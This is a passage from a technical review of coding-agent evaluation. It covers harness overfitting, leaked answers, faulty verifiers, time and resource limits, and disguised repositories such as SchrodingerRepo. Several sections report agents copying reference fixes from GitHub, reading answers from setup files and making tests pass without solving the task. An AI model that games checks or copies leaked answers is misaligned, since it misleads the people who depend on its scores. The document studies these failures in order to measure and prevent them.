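| HarnessEvolve | 68 of 105 (64.76%) | 64 of 105 (60.95%) |
| CHASE | 71 of 105 (67.62%) | 71 of 105 (67.62%) |

HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, or from nine runs to four. HarnessEvolve itself succeeded on four fewer runs, and the initial harness succeeded on one more. CHASE's gain fell from 11.43 to 10.48 points, or from 12 runs to 11. HarnessEvolve's gain therefore shrank by four more runs than CHASE's. Each task was run five times, so one or two unusual tasks could account for that difference. The intervals for the differences in score between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero.

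CHASE's improvement over the initial harness is better supported, with an interval of 1.9 to 22.9 points under the original protocol. The evidence that this change exposes a shortcut is weak. CHASE had tested it on an earlier version of its own harness, using two groups of ten tasks. The change increased the harness's gain by 16 points (eight runs out of 50) in the group where the Challenger searched, and reduced it by 16 points in the confirmation group. The average effect over all 20 tasks is zero, but CHASE archived the change because its rule uses only the confirmation group.

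The comparison also favours CHASE, because CHASE selected its final harness for keeping its gain under this same protocol change, which was new to HarnessEvolve. A fairer test would use a change that was new to both.

The edits in the final harness don't obviously concern field order either. They tell the agent to plan about 15 steps of exploration and remind it to start editing if it has changed no file by step 30. They also add lessons about Ansible, one of the projects in the benchmark. Such lessons can help on held-out tasks from the same project, and reordering the output fields would not expose that benefit. Protocol changes therefore detect only some of the ways a harness can fit a whole benchmark.

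### What the OfficeQA change tested

On OfficeQA, the Challenger proposed moving units and notes in front of each table to test whether an early harness relied on their usual positions. The code that CHASE ran instead moved the text of each search result, in the same order, from a field called `text` to one called `table_context.content`, with a label reading "before". The harness's gain on the tuning questions fell from 8.16 points (eight runs ahead out of 98) to −5.10 (five behind).

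Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well. This did not change the early harness's average score, and it changed the averages of two other harnesses by less than one point. The early harness was evidently sensitive to the new field names or the label, and there is no sign that it relied on the layout behind the 95.2% figure.

The final results on the sealed questions are close. In 228 runs under the original protocol, CHASE was right 157 times, HarnessEvolve 158 times and the initial harness 155 times. After the change, the counts were 155, 153 and 147, so both systems' small leads over the initial harness grew. On OfficeQA Pro V2, a separate set of 90 questions on other documents, CHASE scored 30.37% and HarnessEvolve 24.07%. The interval for that difference just excludes zero, but CHASE's lead of 3.33 points over the initial harness could be chance.

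### The theoretical guarantee

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much gain a harness could lose if every shortcut disappeared. With probability at least 1 − α/2,

lost gain ≤ K · (L + √(8 ln(4a/α) / n)) + (K − 1) · ρ

Here L is the largest lost gain measured on the sealed tasks under any archived protocol, a is the number of archived protocols (including the original), and n is the number of sealed tasks. K is the smallest number of archived changes that together produce a benchmark with no shortcuts. The last term, ρ, allows for changes that do more damage together than separately.

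The result assumes that the sealed tasks are independent random draws from the kind of task that matters, and that the developers froze the harness and the archive before opening the sealed tasks. It also assumes that some combination of archived changes removes every shortcut. On Syn-Ledger, the developers know what a shortcut-free version looks like. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the archive contains only the original protocol and one change, and tags and reversed fields seem very unlikely to remove every shortcut.

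Even if they did, 21 tasks are far too few for the limit to be useful. With a = 2, α = 0.05 and K = 1, the square-root term is √(8 × 5.08 / 21) ≈ 1.39, or 139 percentage points. For OfficeQA's 76 questions, the term is 73 points. Reducing the term to 5 points would take about 16,000 sealed tasks.

Another theorem covers rounds in which the Challenger fails to find a damaging change. It bounds how much of the gain any valid change can remove, but assumes that the Challenger has found the most damaging change that exists on its tasks. In practice, CHASE runs at most two proposals per round, so a failed search is much weaker evidence than the theorem implies.

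### Who decides what a task requires

The software checks can confirm that a question and its answer are unchanged, but someone still has to decide which parts of the protocol an agent may rely on and list the permitted changes for each benchmark. Zhu and colleagues did this themselves. They acknowledge that calling a harness's sensitivity a shortcut means first deciding what the agent's real working environment will guarantee. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* makes a similar point about image classifiers, describing the intended rule as "in the eye of the beholder".

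Zhu and colleagues write that a harness may safely rely on a field's name and nesting if these are part of an interface that developers promise to keep, but their OfficeQA change altered both. The lost gain would be a useful warning to a developer who wants an agent to work with many search tools. It would not be a reason to reject the harness for a company that controls its own search tool and never renames the field.

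A change can also pass the checks and still mislead the agent. In an experiment on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the archived change added a note to every search result saying that its boundary was offset by −10 lines, although neither the text nor its line numbers had moved. A careful agent might follow the note and read the wrong lines, so a lower score could reflect trust in the tool's output. A similar note with +10 lines had not reduced an earlier harness's gain in its confirmation test.

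It is also unclear how much such details matter to coding agents. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) lists output formatting, retry limits and tool wrappers among the choices that can change a model's performance. But *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared different sets of tools for coding agents and found that pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. Results for the initial harness on SWE-Bench Pro V2 also differed little, by one run in 105. A tuned harness could be more sensitive, since tuning can add rules that depend on a format.

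Testing on a second benchmark with different tools avoids some of these judgements, because the layout, formats and feedback all change together. This can reveal damage that a split of the original benchmark would miss. GPT-5.6 Sol had tuned a harness on five benchmarks, including GAIA2, which simulates a personal assistant. When Xu let the model tune the harness further on a sixth, its GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. A newly added rule had made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible to complete. But a second benchmark changes the tasks as well as the protocol, so someone still has to read the failed runs to find the cause. A controlled protocol change makes the cause easier to identify, if the developers decide before tuning which features the agent may rely on.

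## Leaked answers, faulty tests and time limits as other causes of wrong scores

Some runs succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to memorisation or tuning. An agent can find the answer online while it works, a verifier can reject correct work or accept wrong work, and a time limit can stop an agent just before it finishes. Each of these can create a gap between scores on published and new tasks, so researchers need to rule them out before attributing a gap to overfitting.

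A faulty verifier is enough to create a gap. Let q be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, r the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The score is then

S = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

Suppose an agent with no memory of any task correctly solves 70% of both the published and the new tasks. If the published tests reject 2% of correct solutions and accept 30% of wrong ones, the agent scores 77.6% on the published tasks. If the new tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 5% of wrong ones, it scores 64.5% on the new tasks. The faulty tests create a 13-point gap without any overfitting. If both sets of tests had the same error rates, the gap would be zero, though both scores would still be wrong.

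### Answers that agents find during the run

Many published tasks have solutions online, and some benchmarks give agents internet access. An agent that looks up or remembers these solutions does better on published tasks than on new ones. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by rerunning the published tasks without internet access, since the agent can no longer look up solutions but may still remember them.

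On the original SWE-Bench Pro, a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks when the testers blocked GitHub. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, also closed the leaks. One model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Chance should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can't explain most of the 186.

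Other models look up answers far less often. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs on the repaired tasks. The new version of the benchmark prevents this by letting the agent reach only the model's own server. It also removes later commits from each repository. It grades the patch in a fresh container so that changes elsewhere in the agent's container can't affect the result.

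Terminal-Bench has similar leaks. *K2-Horizon* audited 712 attempts at version 2.1 by the largest model in that family, eight for each task, of which 500 passed. GPT-5.6 Sol read the full log of every passing attempt, along with the task, its reference solution and the verifier's output. It flagged 24 passes in which the agent had relied on leaked information or interfered with the checks. In eight of them, the agent read an answer in the task's own setup files, and in nine it copied a fix or solution from a public repository. In another five it used reference results that the supplied files happened to contain, and in the remaining two it made the tests pass without solving the task.

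All 24 came from 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. This assumes that the agent would have failed every attempt without the leak, which is probably too harsh. In the GitHub experiment, about two thirds of the results held up, and the same share here would give a score of about 69%. However, the judge may have missed some cases, and the audit gives no error rate for it.

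In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), Bercovich, a Terminal-Bench reviewer, describes an audit he worked on. It found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks in five public terminal benchmarks without doing the intended work. This figure is the share of vulnerable tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often agents exploit them in ordinary runs.

Some leaks come from the people who submit an agent. Terminal-Bench's notice about its 2.0 leaderboard distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole, from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, for which the company has publicly apologised. QuantFlow submitted its agent Pilot with the tests for each task, which it described as an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both entries.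 It also gave a score of zero to several attempts in which ForgeCode's agent had fetched a solution from the internet.

Submitters must now provide a full log of every passing attempt, and an AI judge checks the logs for reward hacking. Solutions stored in a harness would produce a large overfitting gap. Tests of the model's memory would not find them, so someone has to inspect the submitted software.

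### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a detail of the original fix, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task described earlier. In 26, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. The remaining seven have other faults.

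One of the 26 is `sympy__sympy-18199`. Its description reports that `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, misses one root. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. An agent that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, whose tests are unlikely to be too strict, since o3 passed them consistently, but some may be too lenient.

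In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents examined these in more depth, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249. These counts are the basis of OpenAI's 30% estimate, mentioned earlier, and they led the company to stop recommending the benchmark. Neither count includes faulty tasks that the filter missed.

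Leading models had by then reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but they were the engineers' most common choice of fault on only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. At least 36 passes must therefore have been on tasks with overly strict tests or with missing or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what those tests required, remembered it or found it online, and the score alone can't show which.

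Engineers repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, to produce SWE-Bench Pro V2. For 223 of those tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to run the relevant tests instead of all of the project's tests. Excluding these leaves 257 repaired or removed tasks, or 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers found.

In one of the repaired tasks, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repair added the missing rule to the instructions. To check changes like this, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote the code from the new instructions alone. The repair went ahead only if that code passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, so nearly all of them are solvable,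 though some are easier than before because their instructions are more detailed.

### Tests that accept wrong work

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patches among 11,041 that had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. All 11,041 came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025.

A language model strengthened the tests in two stages. It first wrote new tests for the code that the gold patch affects, concentrating on lines that existing tests did not run. It then wrote "mutants", versions of the gold patch meant to contain a subtle error. Whenever a mutant passed all the tests, the model added a test to catch it. It also relaxed tests that rejected mutants equivalent to the gold patch.

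The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, about one in five, and the average score fell by 14.6 points. The five leading agents lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points each, and the top agent dropped from first to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 if the order stays the same, was 0.82.

These results depend on whether the new tests are fair. In one task, Django has to pass a password to a PostgreSQL program in a new way. Twenty-five patches work when the password is text but fail a new test where it is a number. The gold patch converts the number to text, as a careful programmer might, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so their test may itself check an unstated detail.

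Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where the tests required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. They report an error rate of 10.6%, but the 500 tasks include about 240 on which the new tests rejected no patches. Among the tasks where the new tests rejected a patch, the rate before correction was up to a fifth. Without the 53 tasks, the average fall is 11.2 points.

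They also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. The other 18 had smaller errors, such as a wrong data type. An earlier tool, UTBoost, strengthened the tests for only ten tasks and lowered the average score on the same patches by 0.7 points. Estimates of how much weak tests inflate scores therefore depend heavily on how thoroughly a team searches and on what it thinks a correct patch must do.

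New tasks can have equally weak tests if they also come from pull requests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. Comparing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro would therefore hide most of the inflation, since it affects both. If the new tasks had much stronger tests, scores on SWE-bench Verified could be more than ten points higher than on the new tasks, even without memorisation.

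### How repairs changed Terminal-Bench scores

Terminal tasks can also break after their release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that led to the repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 of them, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve relied on a package, website or other outside resource that had changed since the release. Eight had environment problems, such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

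AI agents searched for faults in task files, earlier runs and users' complaints, and human maintainers decided what to change. Judging by the precision and recall that Buchanan and colleagues report, the agents flagged about 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 that needed repair. The search was useful for finding possible faults, but its results needed human review. Rerunning the reference solution detected drift more reliably, because the solution often fails when its task has drifted.

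The agents' average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from 34.6% to 48.1%, which adds about 4 points to the score on all 89. Five tasks account for about four fifths of this increase. On `polyglot-c-py`, for example, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the new tests accept valid solutions that the old ones rejected. The average pass rate fell on ten of the 28 tasks, but most of these falls were small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest was on `overfull-hbox`, from 53.3% to 36.7%, where the old verifier had accepted wrong output.

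In its release note, Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. The two weakest of the 19 agents lost accuracy. The ranking barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (interval 0.881–0.979), and no agent moved more than three places.

A high correlation is easier to get when a ranking includes both weak and strong agents, because repairs to the benchmark rarely reverse a large difference in scores. Agents with similar scores can still swap places. Opus 4.6 gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicts and GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less, so how they compare depends on the version of the benchmark.

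Faulty tests can also hide overfitting. If memorised tasks raise an agent's score on version 2.0 by 5 points and tests that reject correct work lower it by 5, the agent would score the same on new tasks with sound tests, and a researcher would find no gap.

Developers disagree about how to repair a task whose instructions and tests conflict. Z.ai's Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, an earlier repair of the benchmark, adds what the tests require to the instructions. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changes the tests to accept any correct solution, which Buchanan and colleagues prefer because it reveals nothing to the agent. SWE-Bench Pro V2 almost never changes a test and usually discards a task if its tests are at fault. Two repaired versions of one benchmark can therefore differ in difficulty, so their scores shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

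### Time limits and the gap between harnesses

In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. The verifier still checks whatever the agent has produced when time runs out, and 11.8% of the attempts that timed out passed.

Under the standard time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in Terminus 2. In the conference version of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re put the largest gap at 29.9 points. To find out how much of the difference came from speed, they allowed up to 32 times the usual time. This closed a gap of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and reduced one of about 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini.

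Most of the difference was therefore due to speed. Terminus 2 could complete nearly as many tasks, but it needed longer. Speed probably also explains some of the 8% of variation that Bulut attributed to harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A harness edit that helps an agent finish sooner can raise its score a lot under a tight time limit but hardly at all under a generous one. If the edit speeds up work in general, the gain isn't overfitting, but it may be mistaken for overfitting if it disappears on new tasks with longer limits. Speed still matters to users who have to wait or pay for the work.

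Changing the time limits can also make a leaderboard unfair. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the team withheld a score that would have taken first place because OpenBlock had allowed its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most had a five-minute limit. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. Terminal-Bench accepted that it was an honest mistake. OpenBlock then submitted results with the correct limits and still came first.

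Bercovich argues that a task should be difficult because of the problem it poses, and that very short time limits hide useful information about what agents can do. He would rather see an agent spend 30 minutes working out an approach than 30 minutes waiting for a program to compile. Terminal-Bench's reviewers tried telling agents how much time they had left, but the agents behaved erratically as the deadline approached.

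### Memory, processors and chance

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power specified for the task, while the most generous had no limits. The score was 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest setting.

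Raising the resource limit to three times the specification cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in the score was within the noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On `bn-fit-modify`, a statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages. With little memory, the installation fails before they have written any code, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can carry on.

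The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers used matching setups. By that standard, the leads of about two points that Lee and colleagues reported for Meta-Harness warrant scepticism unless the competing harnesses ran under the same conditions.

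Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. The team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Users can also see from the version number whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the existing attempts, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

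Scores also vary when nothing in the setup changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. An agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points between published and new tasks could therefore be due to chance, even before allowing for differences between the tasks.

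### Checks to make before blaming memory

Researchers need to run these checks on both the published and the new tasks, because a fault in only one set can create or hide a gap between their scores. The last column shows how each fault affects the score of the set that contains it.

| Cause | Check that exposes it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds the answer during the run | Read the logs of passing runs, then rerun the tasks with outside access blocked and leaked files removed | Raises it |
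| Submitter supplies answers or tests | Inspect the harness and its setup files | Raises it |
| Tests reject correct work | Have engineers review failed solutions, and have someone solve the task from the instructions alone | Lowers it, except for agents that guess or remember the hidden detail |
| Tests accept wrong work | Run passing solutions against stronger tests, then review the rejected ones by hand | Raises it |
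| Task has drifted since release | Run the reference solution again | Usually lowers it, but can raise it if the verifier breaks |
| Time limit is too short | Repeat the runs with longer limits | Lowers it, most of all for slow agents |
| Memory or processing power is too low | Repeat the runs at several resource levels and record crashes | Lowers it, most of all for agents that use heavy tools |
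| Results vary by chance | Run the whole benchmark several times | Raises or lowers it |

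## Rewriting a task's surface while keeping the problem

A lower score on new tasks may only mean that they are harder, even when researchers have ruled out leaked answers, faulty tests and tight time limits. Researchers can control for difficulty by applying a surface perturbation to a published task, as with the renamed Django username validators described earlier. An agent should do about as well on this variant as on the original if it understands the problem, and worse if it depends on recognising the task.

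In the toy model from the first section, an agent scores p + (1 − p)m on published tasks, where p is its skill and m its memory. Suppose a surface perturbation removes all of the memory and also changes the agent's skill on these tasks from p to p′. Then

drop = (1 − p)m + (p − p′)

Here (1 − p)m is the overfitting gap, and p − p′ is the difficulty added by rewriting. Agent A in the earlier table has a gap of 10 points. Agent B has memorised none of the tasks, but it would also drop by 10 points if confusing new names lowered its skill from 0.74 to 0.64. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to rewrite some tasks that can't have been in the model's training data. On those tasks m is zero, so any drop comes from added difficulty.

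### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

The recall experiment in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* was preparation for a larger test, in which Chen and colleagues gave agents disguised versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, can generate a new disguise for every run, so later models can't memorise it as they could a fixed set of rewritten tasks. The disguise has four levels:

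1. A language model rewords and reorders the bug report, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. Software replaces the project's own names for files, modules, classes and functions.
3. Software changes the order of the functions and classes within a file.
4. An AI agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same way, bug included.

For the renaming, SchrodingerRepo first collects names from the project's source code, leaving out those that belong to Python or outside libraries. It then splits each name into words and gives every word a substitute. In one mapping, `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name that contains `Query` has it replaced with `Ledger` too.

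The files on disk keep their real names. A translation layer between the agent and the machine swaps in the substitutes whenever the agent reads the bug report, a file or an error message. It puts the real names back in the agent's commands and edits before the machine runs them. It translates back only the substitutes that have already appeared in that run, which reduces the risk of changing an ordinary word by mistake.

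Python must read a parent class before any class that builds on it, so the software maps such dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrote only the code that the patch affects.

They also checked that disguising each task had not changed the problem. For reordered and rewritten code, they ran the project's tests and kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed. The second condition excluded rewrites that accidentally fixed the bug, which would have left the agent with nothing to do. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the original and disguised versions posed the same problem with equivalent information. Even with no faults in a sample of 100, the true fault rate could be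 up to about 3%, or 15 of the 500 tasks.

Running the project's tests can't validate the renaming, because the renaming doesn't change the code on disk. The risk is that the translation layer garbles a correct repair. Researchers could check this directly by writing each gold patch in the substitute names, sending it through the layer and seeing if it still passes.

### Renaming causes most of the drop

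All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a harness with only a command shell, and could take at most 250 actions per task. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over three disguised versions of each task.

| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Renamed paths and symbols | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
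| Reordered definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four together | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four levels, these three models lost 6.0 to 11.2 points. Renaming alone lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which is all of DeepSeek's loss and most of the loss for the other two. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dropped by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Memorisation would explain why its drop was the largest, but so might some other weakness of that model. Running it on the remaining 200 tasks would have helped separate these explanations.

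Rewording the issue did not change two models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because an agent that reads a reworded Django issue still sees Django's real files and class names and could recognise the task from those.

The disguise also increased the average number of actions the agents took, by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4 mini and 116% for DeepSeek. For the last two, more than 80% of the extra actions were spent finding and understanding the relevant code, for instance by searching, reading files or running small experiments.

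The most striking example is `django__django-11999`. Django generates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for certain database fields, and a user complained that it overwrote their own method of the same name. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` directly in `django/db/models/`, found the faulty line and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, the method was called `render_FOO_label` and the code was in `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent listed folders, searched source files and tests, read configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch, but after 217 actions.

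That run came within 33 actions of the limit. Other disguised runs may have failed only because they reached it, particularly with DeepSeek, whose average rose from 46 actions to 100. As with the time limits discussed earlier, repeating the experiment with a higher limit would show how much of the drop comes from agents running out of actions.

The shorter run shows that the agent knew where Django keeps its database code, as any experienced Django developer would, but not that it remembered the bug or its fix. Knowing the code's layout would help as much with a new Django bug as with an old one, so it doesn't contribute to the overfitting gap when the new tasks come from the same projects, though it would add to a gap between scores on Django and scores on a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

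Chen and colleagues also tried the disguise on 144 questions about three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about repositories. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek's from 73.0 to 72.4. Remembering a bug fix helps little with such questions, so if GPT-5.4 mini's drop isn't chance, the model was probably hurt by losing familiar cues about the projects or descriptive names that would help any reader.

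### The control on newer tasks

As a control, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of the benchmark introduced in *SWE-rebench* (2025), whose developers regularly add recent GitHub issues. All 110 are newer than GPT-5.4 mini, the only model in this part of the study. It scored 17.27%, equivalent to 19 solved tasks, with both the original and the disguised repositories. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

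Nineteen solved tasks are too few to support that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, disguising the tasks lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 24% of its original value. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would be four or five tasks, or about 4 points, which chance could easily hide. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice, even at temperature zero. If the same share of the 110 tasks switched at random, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so an observed change of zero would be compatible with a true rise or fall of 6 points. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found even more noise in one agent, measuring a standard deviation of 4.0 points between repeated runs on 100 tasks.

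The control makes it unlikely that the disguise lowered scores on the new tasks by 11 points, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. But added difficulty wouldn't necessarily lower scores on both sets by the same number of points. If confusing names make an agent fail a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise solve, its score falls by about 12 points when it starts at 47%, but only about 4 when it starts at 17%.

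The number of actions is better evidence because all 110 tasks contribute to it, solved or not. On the new tasks, the disguise raised GPT-5.4 mini's average from 15.8 actions to 17.1, an 8% increase, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If strange names made all code equally hard to explore, the two increases should have been similar. The agent evidently benefited from something familiar in the old repositories.

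It still isn't clear whether the agent was familiar with the tasks or only with the projects. Chen and colleagues noticed that the extra work on the new tasks was greatest in old, widely used repositories, which suggests that the set also includes less famous ones. The control therefore probably has both newer tasks and less familiar projects than SWE-bench Verified. Recent issues from Django, SymPy and the other SWE-bench projects would make a better control, because the agent would be familiar with the projects but couldn't have memorised the fixes.

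### Unfamiliar names also make code harder to read

People depend on names too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites research in which renaming significantly reduced programmers' performance. Some of SchrodingerRepo's substitutes are as clear as the originals, such as `render_FOO_label` for `get_FOO_display`. Others could mislead a newcomer. `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software, but it replaces Django's `QuerySet`, which represents records that a program requests from a database.

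Misleading names affect language models in a similar way. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programs whose names had been replaced with close alternatives, with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated program. Models generally did worse as the names became less informative and then misleading, and they often described the code according to the false names. Most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and they worked from short snippets. Misleading names may affect current agents less, because they can run the code to find out what it does.

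Names in a program can also trigger a model's memory. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave models programs from public benchmarks with new inputs and asked them to predict the outputs. They then counted how often a model instead gave the output published with the benchmark for the old input. On a set of programming-contest solutions, Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine programs when they had their original names, five when the names were made of look-alike characters, and three when the names were misleading. Confusing names might cause a wrong answer, but they wouldn't lead a model to the published output. The counts are small, but they suggest that familiar names help a model retrieve what it has memorised.

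The same study found that renaming makes code harder to interpret. After renaming, GPT-4o's score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. With the original names, it recognised one class as a Minesweeper game, but without them it only described updates to a grid. Renaming can therefore lower a score by removing cues to memory or useful information, and SchrodingerRepo removes both at once.

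A rewrite can also make code harder to work with while every test still passes. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this deliberately to test how well agents follow connections between files. It routed imports through chains of four intermediate files, placed decoys near the file that needed repair, and moved constants into separate data files. The average score of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The test-based checks used for SchrodingerRepo would not detect this kind of added difficulty.

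### Random variants from 14 rewrites

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, made smaller changes to the code and ran each agent many more times. Their Variant Distribution Language (VDL) is a small programming language for describing how to generate random variants of a repository from 14 rewrites that preserve behaviour. Some rewrites resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition, or replacing a local variable's name with a synonym. Others produce clutter that no developer would add, such as code that never runs or a string split in two.

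Two of the rewrites add decoys. They take a method name or a piece of text from the bug report and insert it elsewhere as an unreachable method or an unused string. An agent that searches the repository for words from the report will find the decoys along with the real code.

For each variant, the program follows these steps:

1. Choose three of the 14 rewrites at random.
2. For each rewrite, draw a random probability between 0 and 1.
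3. Select every file that the gold patch changes, and select each other source file with that probability.
4. Apply the rewrite at 70% of the suitable places in each selected file.

The program applies each keyword's decoys to at most about ten files. Without that limit, agents often noticed the strange code and used Git to restore the original. The rewrites in a typical variant target about 7% of the repository's source lines, not counting the lines they add.

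Preserving behaviour across a whole repository is difficult because edits that look harmless can break code. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers, but if `a` and `b` are text, the change joins them in the wrong order. Even adding an unused variable can change the result if a function inspects its own list of variables. VDL therefore skips any place where it can't establish that the rewrite is safe.

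To test these safeguards, Mahmud and colleagues applied each rewrite wherever it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test changed its result. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant before giving it to an agent, and they never rewrote the test files. The rewrites could still change behaviour that no test covers.

### Why both versions need repeated runs

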